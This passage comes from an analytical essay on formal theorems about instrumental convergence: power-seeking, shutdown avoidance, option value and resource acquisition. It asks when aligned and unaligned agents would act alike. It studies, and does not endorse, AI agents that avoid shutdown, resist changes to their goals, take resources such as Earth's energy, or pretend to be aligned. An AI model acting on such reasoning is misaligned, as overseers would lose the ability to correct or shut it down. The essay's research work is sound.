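The assumption is least plausible for the aligned agent, because its developers chose its goal, or tried to, based on how an agent with that goal would act. Suppose they succeeded in building an agent that shuts down whenever its owners ask, while the unaligned agent's goal is a random draw and 90% of goals favour staying on. When the owners ask both agents to shut down, the two will act alike only 10% of the time, or 1% if the majority rises to 99%. A larger majority makes agreement more likely only if the aligned agent's goal is in that majority, and we can't tell whether it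 is without knowing something about the agent itself.

### How strong are the biases in random goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks how much we could predict from it. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires assign a score to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected score, and that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. He also assumes that the scores are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes others.

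Gallow proved that in a single decision with no later choices, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse, as long as their expected consequences differ. This holds even if one action would save her life and the other would end it. With only two actions available, p is therefore 1/2.

When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, a small bias can appear towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow assumes here that all the scores come from the same bell curve. An action with a certain result is worth Sia's score for that one world. An action that could lead to either of two worlds, with equal probability, is worth the average of their scores, and averages are less often extreme. The action with the certain result is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst.

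In Gallow's illustration, three actions have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. Two independent agents facing that decision would pick the same action 33.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% if each action were equally likely. Gallow also proved that when Sia can care about which action she takes, each of n actions has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1). With three actions, each has a chance of at least 25%, so none can have a chance above 50%.

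The biases can be much larger when one choice leads to another. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Her first decision compares one prize with the best of all the others. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait with probability 0.9. Two independent agents would then make the same choice on the first day 82% of the time. This is the bias towards keeping options open that Turner and colleagues found.

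Gallow found a similar bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose new desires would lead Sia to choose prize a, while her present ones leave her free to choose a or b. Changing her desires is worthwhile only if the world where she changes and gets a is better than both worlds where she doesn't change. If the three worlds are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

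Gallow did not find a general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. A preference for having more choices later can work against survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette opens up many more plans than the safe option, so a Sia who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play. He also doubts that a bias towards having more choices would make Sia want a world without people, since other agents tend to create decisions for her to make.

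An option can also be more likely than each of the alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow points out that someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

### Similar outcomes, similar values

A good objection to Gallow's assumption of independence is that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Someone who wants a clinic on the north side of the street probably wouldn't mind having it on the south side, and either fact about them is strong evidence for the other.

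This objection has little effect on the result that any two actions are equally likely to be preferred. Correlated scores can still come from a distribution that is symmetric between likes and dislikes, so that reversing every departure from the average gives an equally probable set of desires. Each set that favours one action then has an equally probable counterpart that favours the other.

The bias towards more choices is less robust. Suppose the first of the ten prizes is an umbrella and the other nine are nearly identical chocolate bars. Waiting then gives Sia little more than one alternative to the umbrella, so the probability that she waits falls from 0.9 to about a half, and agreement between two independent agents falls from 82% to about 50%. Correlation between scores can also weaken the bias against leaving things to chance, because the average of two nearly equal scores is about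 as spread out as either score alone.

Dreamland is a problem for the same reason, because it contains many states that hardly anyone would care to tell apart. Both cases show that the number of available outcomes matters only as far as agents value them differently. An argument based on the trillions of things an AI could do while switched on therefore needs some account of how many of the differences among them would matter to the AI's goals.

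Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems will have. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines language models' behaviour, similarly concludes that critiques like his don't remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden".

### Would a large enough majority settle it?

Defenders of the theorems can reply that the majority Turner expected in the real world is so large that it leaves hardly any exceptions. If only one goal in a million favours shutdown, two agents with randomly drawn goals will both avoid it with probability at least 0.999998, even if the draws are correlated.

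This reply helps most with the unaligned agent. If someone knows only that its goal came from a process with no bias towards accepting shutdown, a majority of a million to one is a strong reason to expect it to stay on. The reply doesn't help with an aligned agent that developers built to accept shutdown, because they were looking for one of the exceptions. Such goals could be hard to find because they are rare, but once the developers have found one, the number of goals they passed over doesn't affect how the agent behaves.

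Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. In their discussion, they write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power only "in the absence of prior information". We do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

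Designers' intentions can easily outweigh the number of goals that favour each outcome. Suppose three goals favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, and designers are nine times as likely to choose any given goal of the rarer kind. The odds that the finished agent stays on are then three to nine, a 25% chance, even though 75% of goals favour staying on. If designers can't tell the two kinds of goal apart, the chance remains 75%. The chance therefore depends on how good designers are at choosing goals, which the theorems don't measure.

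Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that anyone who claims good rewards are difficult to choose has to argue for it, and that without such an argument the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

If safe rewards are hard to specify, many attempts to build an aligned agent will fail, and two failed attempts might behave alike. But comparing an aligned agent with an unaligned one assumes that one attempt succeeded, and the difficulty of succeeding doesn't determine what the successful agent does at a fork.

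### Counting only the goals that fit the training

A more promising reply is to count only the goals that are consistent with how the agent behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that training shapes what an agent wants, and they ask what the remaining goals favour in a situation new to the agent.

Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's learned action is the best one in each state it visited during training. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior is compatible with both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end. In an experiment they cite, researchers moved the coin, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

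The proof uses swaps again, but only among states the agent didn't visit in training. Krakovna and Kramar reason that swapping the rewards of those states doesn't affect the training record, so it turns one goal compatible with that record into another. The agent then reaches a new state where it can choose to shut down. In this model, it can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly.

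Let V be the number of visits the agent can expect to make to one of these other states, with later visits counting for less. Suppose V is greater than 1 and shutdown is still the best choice. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than that state, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but could have collected the other reward V times. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one V times by staying on, so shutting down is no longer best.

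If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, again ignoring ties. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay permanently qualifies if it is no more than 22 steps away. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor closer to 1, it could be much further away.

This result is more relevant to the pair than the earlier theorems are, because an aligned and an unaligned agent could have the same training record. Suppose two bookkeeping programs handled the clinic's accounts identically in training, one because it wants accurate books and the other because it wants its supervisor's approval. Their agreement in training doesn't follow from the claim about most goals in the set, because a goal had to fit the training record to be in the set at all. In a new situation the two programs could immediately act differently,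 as an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the end of the level do when the coin moves.

The result does not settle what the two agents do about shutdown in the new situation. The fraction n/(n + 1) applies to a goal drawn uniformly at random from the set, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplifying assumption. Developers who wanted an aligned agent would try to make some goals in the set far more likely than others. Clark writes that the result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it".

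The proof also makes other assumptions that matter for a given pair. It requires that rewards are never negative. If every available activity had a reward of −1, an agent that shut down and received −1 once would do better than one that kept receiving it, so the argument would fail. The proof also assumes that the shutdown state is new and that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. If developers included shutdown requests in training and the agent complied, its goal would have to make complying best in those cases, and the proof would no longer cover them.

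Turner has since rejected this style of reasoning altogether. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking theorems. He mainly argues against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to be aligned while pursuing other ends, because more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training.

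Turner quotes a parallel from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums. Almost all the functions that fit the sample perfectly give wrong answers to most of the remaining sums, since the sample doesn't constrain those answers. If we went only by the number of functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice, networks trained on this problem get new sums right, because training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

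The parallel applies closely to Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, which also treats every way of filling in the unseen cases as equally likely. But the parallel doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown, because if training favours goals that extend simply to new cases, a simple goal such as "finish the task" might still give an agent reason to stay on. The share of trained agents that avoid shutdown could be higher or lower than n/(n + 1), and we would need evidence about how training generalises to find out which.

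A result about every agent of a certain kind would avoid these difficulties, since it could cover both agents in the pair. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a related reason to look for more general results. A result that needs substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment can give only limited support to a thesis meant to hold across a wide range of both.

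## Which steps would every agent take?

A result that holds for every goal applies to any two agents, regardless of whether their goals are correlated or whether developers deliberately sought an unusual one. The share p from the previous section is then 1, so the guaranteed agreement, 2p − 1, is also 1.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proved a result of this kind in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but only for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent scores each outcome, weights the scores by probability and chooses the plan with the highest total. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it.

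### A vacant plot

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses some of the branches, and the others are random with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Only these final outcomes have utility, whereas the agents in Turner and colleagues' model collect rewards along the way.

Suppose a vacant plot in a town will become a clinic, a school or a factory. Any plan for influencing the decision gives each building some probability, and the list of these probabilities is called a lottery. An agent's option set contains every lottery it could produce from its present position. If it can produce two lotteries, it can also choose between them at random, with any odds, so the set includes all their mixtures. An agent choosing between two branches of the tree compares the best lottery it could get on each.

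With three outcomes, we can picture the lotteries as points in a triangle. At each corner, one building is certain to be built, and at the centre each building has a probability of 1/3. A program that does nothing leaves the plot to chance, so its option set is just the centre. A campaign fund would let it choose one building and raise that building's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The three resulting lotteries, one for each building, are the corners of a smaller triangle around the centre, and the program can reach any point inside it.

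Every agent that cares which of the three buildings gets built prefers to have the fund. Expected utility is like the height of a board laid over the triangle. The agent's goal determines which way the board tilts, and the board is flat only if the agent doesn't care what gets built. The fund lets the agent move some distance from the centre in every direction, so if the board tilts at all, the agent can move uphill.

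Arithmetic gives the same answer. Doing nothing is worth the average of the three utilities. The fund gives the agent's favourite building a probability of 3/5 and each of the others 1/5, so it improves on doing nothing by

2/5 × (highest utility − average utility)

The gain is positive unless all three utilities are equal. A program that values the factory at 1 and the clinic and school at 0 gains 4/15. An aligned program whose owners would be equally happy with a clinic or a school values each of those at 1 and the factory at 0, and it gains 2/15. Both programs take the fund, although each will spend it on something the other values at 0.

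### Four ways to have more power

To decide whether power is a convergent goal, Tarsney imagines an agent with a random utility function. Every rearrangement of its utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, much as in Turner and colleagues' orbits. No range of goals has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If two options are equally good, it picks one at random.

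He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of option sets, based on how this agent chooses between a higher-ranked set and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it takes the higher one with probability 1. Weak and strict convergence are majority claims, so they have the problems described in the previous section.

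Tarsney applies these definitions to four ways in which one option set can give more power than another.

| The more powerful option set | Strength of convergence | What two given agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: it contains the whole of the other set, and more | Strict | Neither loses by taking it, but one may gain nothing |
| Interiority: it extends beyond the other set in every direction | Absolute | Both take it |
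| Permuted inclusion: it contains a relabelled copy of the other set, and more | Weak | They may split |
| Permuted interiority: it extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict | They may split |

The campaign fund is a case of interiority. A fund that could only help the clinic would be a case of simple inclusion. The factory program would have no use for it, but having it would do no harm, because the program could leave the money unspent. Inclusion therefore removes any reason to refuse the larger set without giving every agent a reason to accept it.

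Tarsney introduced the relabelled versions because an agent's power, on this understanding, shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. His counterexample to strict convergence for permuted inclusion can be set up with the two programs. Suppose the first branch gives the clinic a probability of 1/2, the factory 1/3 and the school 1/6. The second branch lets the program choose between giving the clinic 1/3 and the factory 1/2, or the clinic 1/6 and the factory 2/3, with the school at 1/6 either way.

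If we swap the labels "clinic" and "factory", the second branch contains the first branch's only lottery and one more. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers the clinic to the factory, and the second if it prefers the factory. The extra lottery helps only agents who would have taken the second branch without it. A random agent is equally likely to take either branch, and a clinic program and a factory program always take different branches.

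Extending the set around the relabelled copy breaks the tie, but some agents still choose the other branch. Suppose the first branch gives the clinic a probability of 0.6 and the factory and school 0.2 each. The second starts with the factory at 0.6 and the clinic and school at 0.2 each, and lets the agent move 0.1 of probability from any building to any other. An agent that wants only the factory or only the school takes the second branch. An agent that wants only the clinic takes the first, because the clinic's probability is 0.6 there and at most 0.3 in the second.

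So only interiority determines what both agents in an arbitrary pair will do. Gallow complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney concedes that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences. An agent that strictly gains from a larger option set will accept at least a small risk to get it, though how much risk it will accept depends on its goal. He also argues that familiar goals such as survival are special cases.

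### Survival, information and money

A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, so it has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could get that lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it a larger option set, usually one that extends in every direction. Tarsney describes this as "a modicum of idealization".

The idealisation matters more when someone has asked the agent to shut down. Suppose an aligned program's owners make that request, and the program cares whether it complied. If it stays on, even to do nothing, it has ignored them and can no longer produce the outcome in which it obeyed at once. Its option set after refusing therefore doesn't contain the lottery it gave up, so neither inclusion nor interiority applies.

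Tarsney's argument about information draws on Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. The theorem holds that an agent maximising expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea to earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the logician Janina Hosiasson.

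Suppose each program has to hire one of two lobbyists, only one of whom is competent, and doesn't know which. Choosing at random gets the competent one half the time, while following a free reference gets the competent one 80% of the time. Both programs should read the reference, since each wants a competent lobbyist.

The proof compares two ways of adding up. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the probability of that result times the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result separately. An agent that doesn't look has to use the same act for all of them. So the theorem comes down to

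Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the observation shows. Free information is a case of inclusion because an agent can always look and then act as if it hadn't.

Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that an observation is free only if it has no downside by the agent's own standards, including lost time and opportunities. The observation also mustn't affect the events on which the agent's success depends. Reading a councillor's private letters might be free for the factory program but not for an aligned program whose owners care about privacy. The theorem would then apply only to the factory program.

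Ahmed and Salow also argue that looking can do harm even when it costs nothing. Suppose a clock has one hand and sixty unmarked positions. If the hand points to 53, someone who glances at it learns only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the true number is odd. Likewise, it favours "odd" when the true number is even. Suppose also that a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents, and the winning bet pays a dollar. Someone who hasn't looked declines both bets, while someone who has looked buys the losing one.

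Good's proof assumes that the different things you might learn exclude one another, but here they overlap. Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle, that being free to make your act depend on the true answer to a question never lowers your expected payoff. You could, for example, program a computer to place the bet according to where the hand actually points. Ignoring the answer is one of the available programs, so the larger menu contains the smaller one. This is the same reasoning as inclusion, but it doesn't assume that learning always enlarges the menu.

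Another exception could affect the aligned agent in particular. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible accounts of how such agents choose. An aligned program might have imprecise desires if its owners haven't decided how much better a clinic would be than a school and it doesn't choose a number for them.

Money, energy and computing power are the resources most like the campaign fund. If they improve an agent's chances of success whatever its goal, they extend its option set in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", and interiority is easy to break. If an agent can already guarantee that nobody builds the factory, its option set reaches the edge of the triangle where the factory's probability is zero, and no option set can extend past that edge. More money would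 then not help an agent that wants only to prevent the factory.

How an agent gets the money can matter too. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To represent such scruples in a decision tree, we would have to treat a clinic built with stolen money as a different outcome from one built with honestly earned money. The thief's options would then no longer include all of the honest agent's. Tarsney similarly concedes that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action. He suggests that the weaker forms of convergence could survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. But developers who trained an agent to have that aversion do know something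 about its preferences.

### A fund or a veto?

Many choices are between different kinds of power rather than different amounts. Suppose a program could get a legal veto instead of the campaign fund. The veto would let it rule out any one building, and each of the other two would then have a probability of 1/2. The programs' expected utilities would be as follows.

| Program | Do nothing | Fund | Veto |
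|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: values clinic and school at 1, factory at 0 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Factory: values factory at 1, clinic and school at 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one. Such an agent mainly wants to avoid the few bad outcomes, so the aligned program takes the veto. An agent that is "hard to please" finds most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst one and wants to raise the chance of the few it likes, so the factory program takes the fund. More generally, on a scale where an agent's worst building is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, the agent prefers the veto if the middle building is worth more than 1/3.

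This construction proves his Proposition 5, which rules out a convergent ranking of all option sets by power. If nearly all the probability is on goals like the aligned program's, with each building equally likely to be the unwanted one, a random agent will almost certainly take the veto. If nearly all of it is instead on goals like the factory program's, with each building equally likely to be the favourite, a random agent will almost certainly take the fund. A complete ranking has to put the fund first, put the veto first or rank them equally, and each of these is wrong for at least one of the two distributions.

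Giving each option set a numerical score doesn't show which steps every agent would take. One score that Tarsney considers is the average, over every possible set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give that set. The veto scores about 0.69 on this measure and the fund 0.65, but the factory program would still choose the fund.

In the same example, interiority gives two agents a shared reason to reject the weakest option but doesn't make them choose the same strong one. Tarsney's definitions concern choices between two options. The centre of the triangle lies inside both the fund's option set and the veto's, so every agent that isn't indifferent would choose either one over doing nothing. But if the aligned program and the factory program can choose among all three, one takes the veto and the other takes the fund. Interiority would make them choose the same option only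 if one option extended beyond all the others in every direction.

### When nearly everything is within reach

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the example, its option set is the whole triangle. Every other option set fits inside the triangle, so inclusion always ranks absolute power first, without the difficulty of comparing a fund with a veto. Absolute power would raise the factory program's expected utility to 1, from 3/5 with the fund.

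No agent in this model does worse by having absolute power, as long as getting it requires no sacrifice, but some gain nothing. The aligned program with a veto can already guarantee a building its owners like, so its expected utility is 1 with or without absolute power. The same is true of any agent that can already guarantee one of its favourite outcomes.

Real agents are very unlikely ever to have absolute power. But Tarsney observes that expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive as absolute power. He expects this lesser power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expect something very good without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

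His results are less informative about a world with many strong rivals, where nobody comes close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries serious risks and closes off other possibilities, such as a quiet private life. The option sets then tend to overlap without either containing the other, and often can't be compared using the four rankings. His definitions also leave open whether one agent's gain in power reduces another's.

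### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier proved a theorem about resources. They worked out how much an agent would have to care about a place to have a reason not to take anything from it, and they did so without assuming that resources help every agent.

Their model divides the world into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent chooses a plan that maximizes the total value it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

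A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region where no action loses resources and at least one produces something new. It may need resources at the start. One example is building solar panels, which uses energy and later returns more. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

If the agent is indifferent to a region and can take a free lunch there, at least one optimal plan includes a productive action in that region, whatever the agent values elsewhere. But other optimal plans might leave the region alone, because the agent might have no use for what it would gain there.

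The stronger theorem requires the resources to be useful. Let u be the most value the agent can achieve outside the region without the region's resources. Let U be the value of a plan for the other regions that a cheap lunch would make possible, using only resources the plan leaves spare. Finally, let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. If

U > u + Δ

then every optimal plan includes a productive action in the region. In the worst case the agent loses Δ there, and it gains more than that elsewhere.

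Suppose energy from a town would add 5 to what each program can achieve elsewhere. If the factory program is indifferent to the town, Δ is 0 and all its optimal plans take something. If the difference between a thriving town and a ruined one is worth 100 to the aligned program, the condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with no use for extra resources. It covers both programs most easily in a place neither cares about, such as a sunny, empty desert.

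Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the hope that a powerful AI would ignore humans. They argue that the far greater supply of energy in space doesn't justify this hope, because an indifferent agent could take Earth's energy too. Defending the hope would require showing that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. They think this is implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

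An agent that cares about a region may still transform it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universce in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and cares about some regions more than others. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to repair, it burns every bit there or all but one. If it does care about the region, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0.

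Thorstad treats this kind of result as a claim about trade-offs between values that depends little on instrumental convergence. He adds that someone has to argue, rather than assume, that advanced agents will lack the moral motivation to spare humanity. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a blog post that explains the proofs, objected more broadly that nobody can prove instrumental convergence as a mathematical fact. In the commenter's view, people can only build toy models in which something like it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the model's details. The commenter expected the result to hold across many such models.

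Even where the theorem covers both agents, it guarantees only that each will take at least one productive action in the region, not which action or when. Two agents can also use resources in the same general way and still do opposite things. In the toy universe, both can burn one bit to repair another without having any move in common. Suppose each of two regions has one 1 and one 0, and neither agent has any stored energy. An aligned agent that cares more about the humans' region burns the 0 in the other region and uses the energy to turn the humans' 0 into a 1. An unaligned agent with the opposite priorities burns the humans' 0 to turn the other region's 0 into a 1.

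## When do two agents follow the same whole path?

Even if most goals favour each step of a path, most goals may not favour the whole path. Suppose an accumulation path has ten steps, and 90% of goals favour each one. The share of goals that favour all ten could be anything from 0 to 90%.

If 90% of goals favour each of ten steps, the share that favours the whole path is 90% when the same tenth of goals opposes every step. A goal of being switched off might do this, because it conflicts with every step that keeps the agent running. The share is 0 if a different tenth opposes each step. For example, a corridor might have ten doors with a different prize behind each, and ten equally common goals might each value a different prize. Nine in ten goals then favour walking past any given door, but no agent would walk past all ten. If the steps are independent, meaning that whether a goal favours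 one step doesn't help predict whether it favours the others, the share is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Two agents with independently drawn goals would then both follow the whole path only about 12% of the time.

Larger majorities at each step guarantee that a larger share of goals favours the whole path. At worst, the opposing shares add up, so if 1% of goals oppose each of ten steps, at least 90% favour all ten. If one goal in a million opposes each step, at least 99.9% favour a path of a thousand steps. But every step needs a majority of this size. Staying switched on might have one, but buying steel rather than holding cash probably doesn't.

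Turner and colleagues noted the problem in a footnote about POWER. They had proved that, in the two-room building, L1 has at least as much POWER as Off for most distributions over reward functions, and that R1 has at least as much as L1 for most distributions. They pointed out that this doesn't prove most distributions put all three states in that order, because the two comparisons may hold for different distributions. The orbit with a single reward of 1 is an extreme case. If we calculate POWER separately for each of its eight members, L1 has more POWER than Off when the 1 is on L1 or L2, and R1 has more than L1 when the 1 is on R1 or R2, but both are never true of the same member.

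Turner and colleagues warned that Theorem 6.13, which is about patient agents, covers where such agents tend to end up but not which actions they tend to take to get there. We also can't assume that agents always move towards more POWER, because for most goals gaining more can be a detour, like the upgrade in Turner's teleporting example. Turner and colleagues explained that POWER depends on the mean value across goals, while an action's chance of being optimal is more like a median. A large benefit to a few goals raises the mean without changing what is best for most goals.

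### A fund and ten projects

Suppose a program has enough money for one project. It can pay for a well today, or put the money in a bank and later choose one of nine other projects, including the clinic and the factory. The bank is a hub, a state that leads to many endings. Each of the ten projects is equally likely to be the program's favourite, and the program loses nothing by waiting.

Banking the money is the best first step for 90% of goals. Two programs with independently drawn goals therefore take the same first step 82% of the time, as in Gallow's game with ten prizes. They fund the same project 10% of the time. In 72% of cases, they both go to the bank and then choose different projects.

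These figures include cases where both programs have the same favourite. When their favourites differ, as they would for an aligned and an unaligned agent with conflicting goals, the programs take the same first step 80% of the time and never fund the same project.

Adding projects at the bank makes two independent programs more likely to take the same first step, because more of their possible goals involve going there, but less likely to fund the same project, because they have more to choose from. With 99 projects at the bank instead of nine, the programs would take the same first step 98% of the time but fund the same project only 1% of the time.

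If we know one program's goal is the clinic and the other's is the factory, we don't need these probabilities, because both will certainly bank the money and then take different paths. For known goals like these, the relevant theory describes which changes to a reward function change an agent's behaviour.

### Different rewards for the same goal

Some reward functions look different but lead to the same path in every environment. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. A less obvious case comes from reward shaping, in which developers add rewards to guide a system while it learns.

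Careless shaping can change the goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching its destination. Suppose it also gets 3 points for every move in the right direction. It now gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting, it can do better by repeating this forever than by arriving. Klassen also quotes a real experiment in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point because the researchers had rewarded it for moving towards the goal but not punished it for moving away.

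The remedy is to take away 3 points for every move back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential. Then adding

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities are. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the destination.

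The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Each state's potential comes in with a plus sign when the agent arrives and goes out with a minus sign when it leaves, so nearly everything cancels. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. The second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and can't change their ranking. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its start and end points but not on the route.

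Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward that isn't a shaping term of this form changes the optimal policies for at least one original reward function in at least one environment. Their proof allowed for every possible set of transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds if we know that some moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states.

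Shaping and rescaling therefore guarantee a shared path in every environment, but only because the two agents have the same goal, so they can't explain why an aligned and an unaligned agent would act alike.

### Different goals on the same path

Two agents with different goals can follow the same path in a particular environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it does what the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

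Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this kind of agreement occurs, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In a given environment, reward functions R₁ and R₂ make the same actions optimal in every state exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Ψ(s) is the most that the second agent can collect starting from s. The condition means that the first agent's best actions cost the second agent nothing, while every other action costs it something.

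We can apply this to the program with five states: Start, Funded, Clinic, Factory and Off. The first agent is the clinic program. The second values Clinic at 1, Factory at f and Off at x, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it also goes to the clinic, Ψ is 10 at Clinic, 9 at Funded and 8.1 at Start. Choosing the factory from Funded would be worth 9f, so f must be less than 1. Switching off from Start would be worth 9x, so x must be less than 0.9. Every program that meets these two conditions acts like the clinic program in this environment, even if it values a factory almost as much as a clinic.

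All of these programs end up at the clinic. For programs to share only the accumulation path, the condition needs to hold only at Start. Earning is best there for any program that assigns a high enough value to at least one building, no matter which. The factory program meets this weaker condition, so it follows the same accumulation path as the others but doesn't end up at the clinic.

An observer who sees only the path, and not what the agent would have done elsewhere, can rule out even fewer goals. Skalse and colleagues showed that for two agents to follow the same path, their best actions need to match only in the states they visit. The second agent's rewards in other states can vary widely, as long as leaving the path wouldn't give it more total reward. Two agents could therefore act identically for years while having opposite plans for an emergency that never happens.

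Agreement can also disappear when the environment changes. Suppose earning always leads from Start to Funded. Then the reward for trying to earn and ending up in Off has no effect, so it could be any number. If a new law makes some businesses fail, that number might determine whether the program tries to earn. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions can give every action the same expected reward in one environment but differ in another. There, the second can give any expected rewards to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed. This strong result depends on letting the reward for an action vary with where the action leads.

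### When must two goals part?

Ng and colleagues proved their converse for additions that must be safe for every original goal. Amin and Singh (2016) answered the question for a given pair of goals in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions that assign a number to each state lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with those states if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

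Two agents can be compared by rescaling each agent's reward function so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1. If the rescaled scores differ for any state, the agents will act differently in some environment. This rescaling works for every reward function except one that gives every state the same number. An agent with that goal is indifferent to everything it does, so it could imitate any other agent, and no amount of observation can rule out that goal.

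A direct choice between the two buildings is enough to separate the clinic and factory programs. Agents can also agree on the best and worst outcomes but differ about something in between. Suppose both value the clinic at 1 and the factory at 0, but one values the school at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. They can choose either the school for certain or a lottery with a 60% chance of the clinic and a 40% chance of the factory. The lottery is worth 0.6 to both, so the first agent chooses the school and the second chooses the lottery. Any such lottery with a chance of the clinic between 40% and 90% would separate them.

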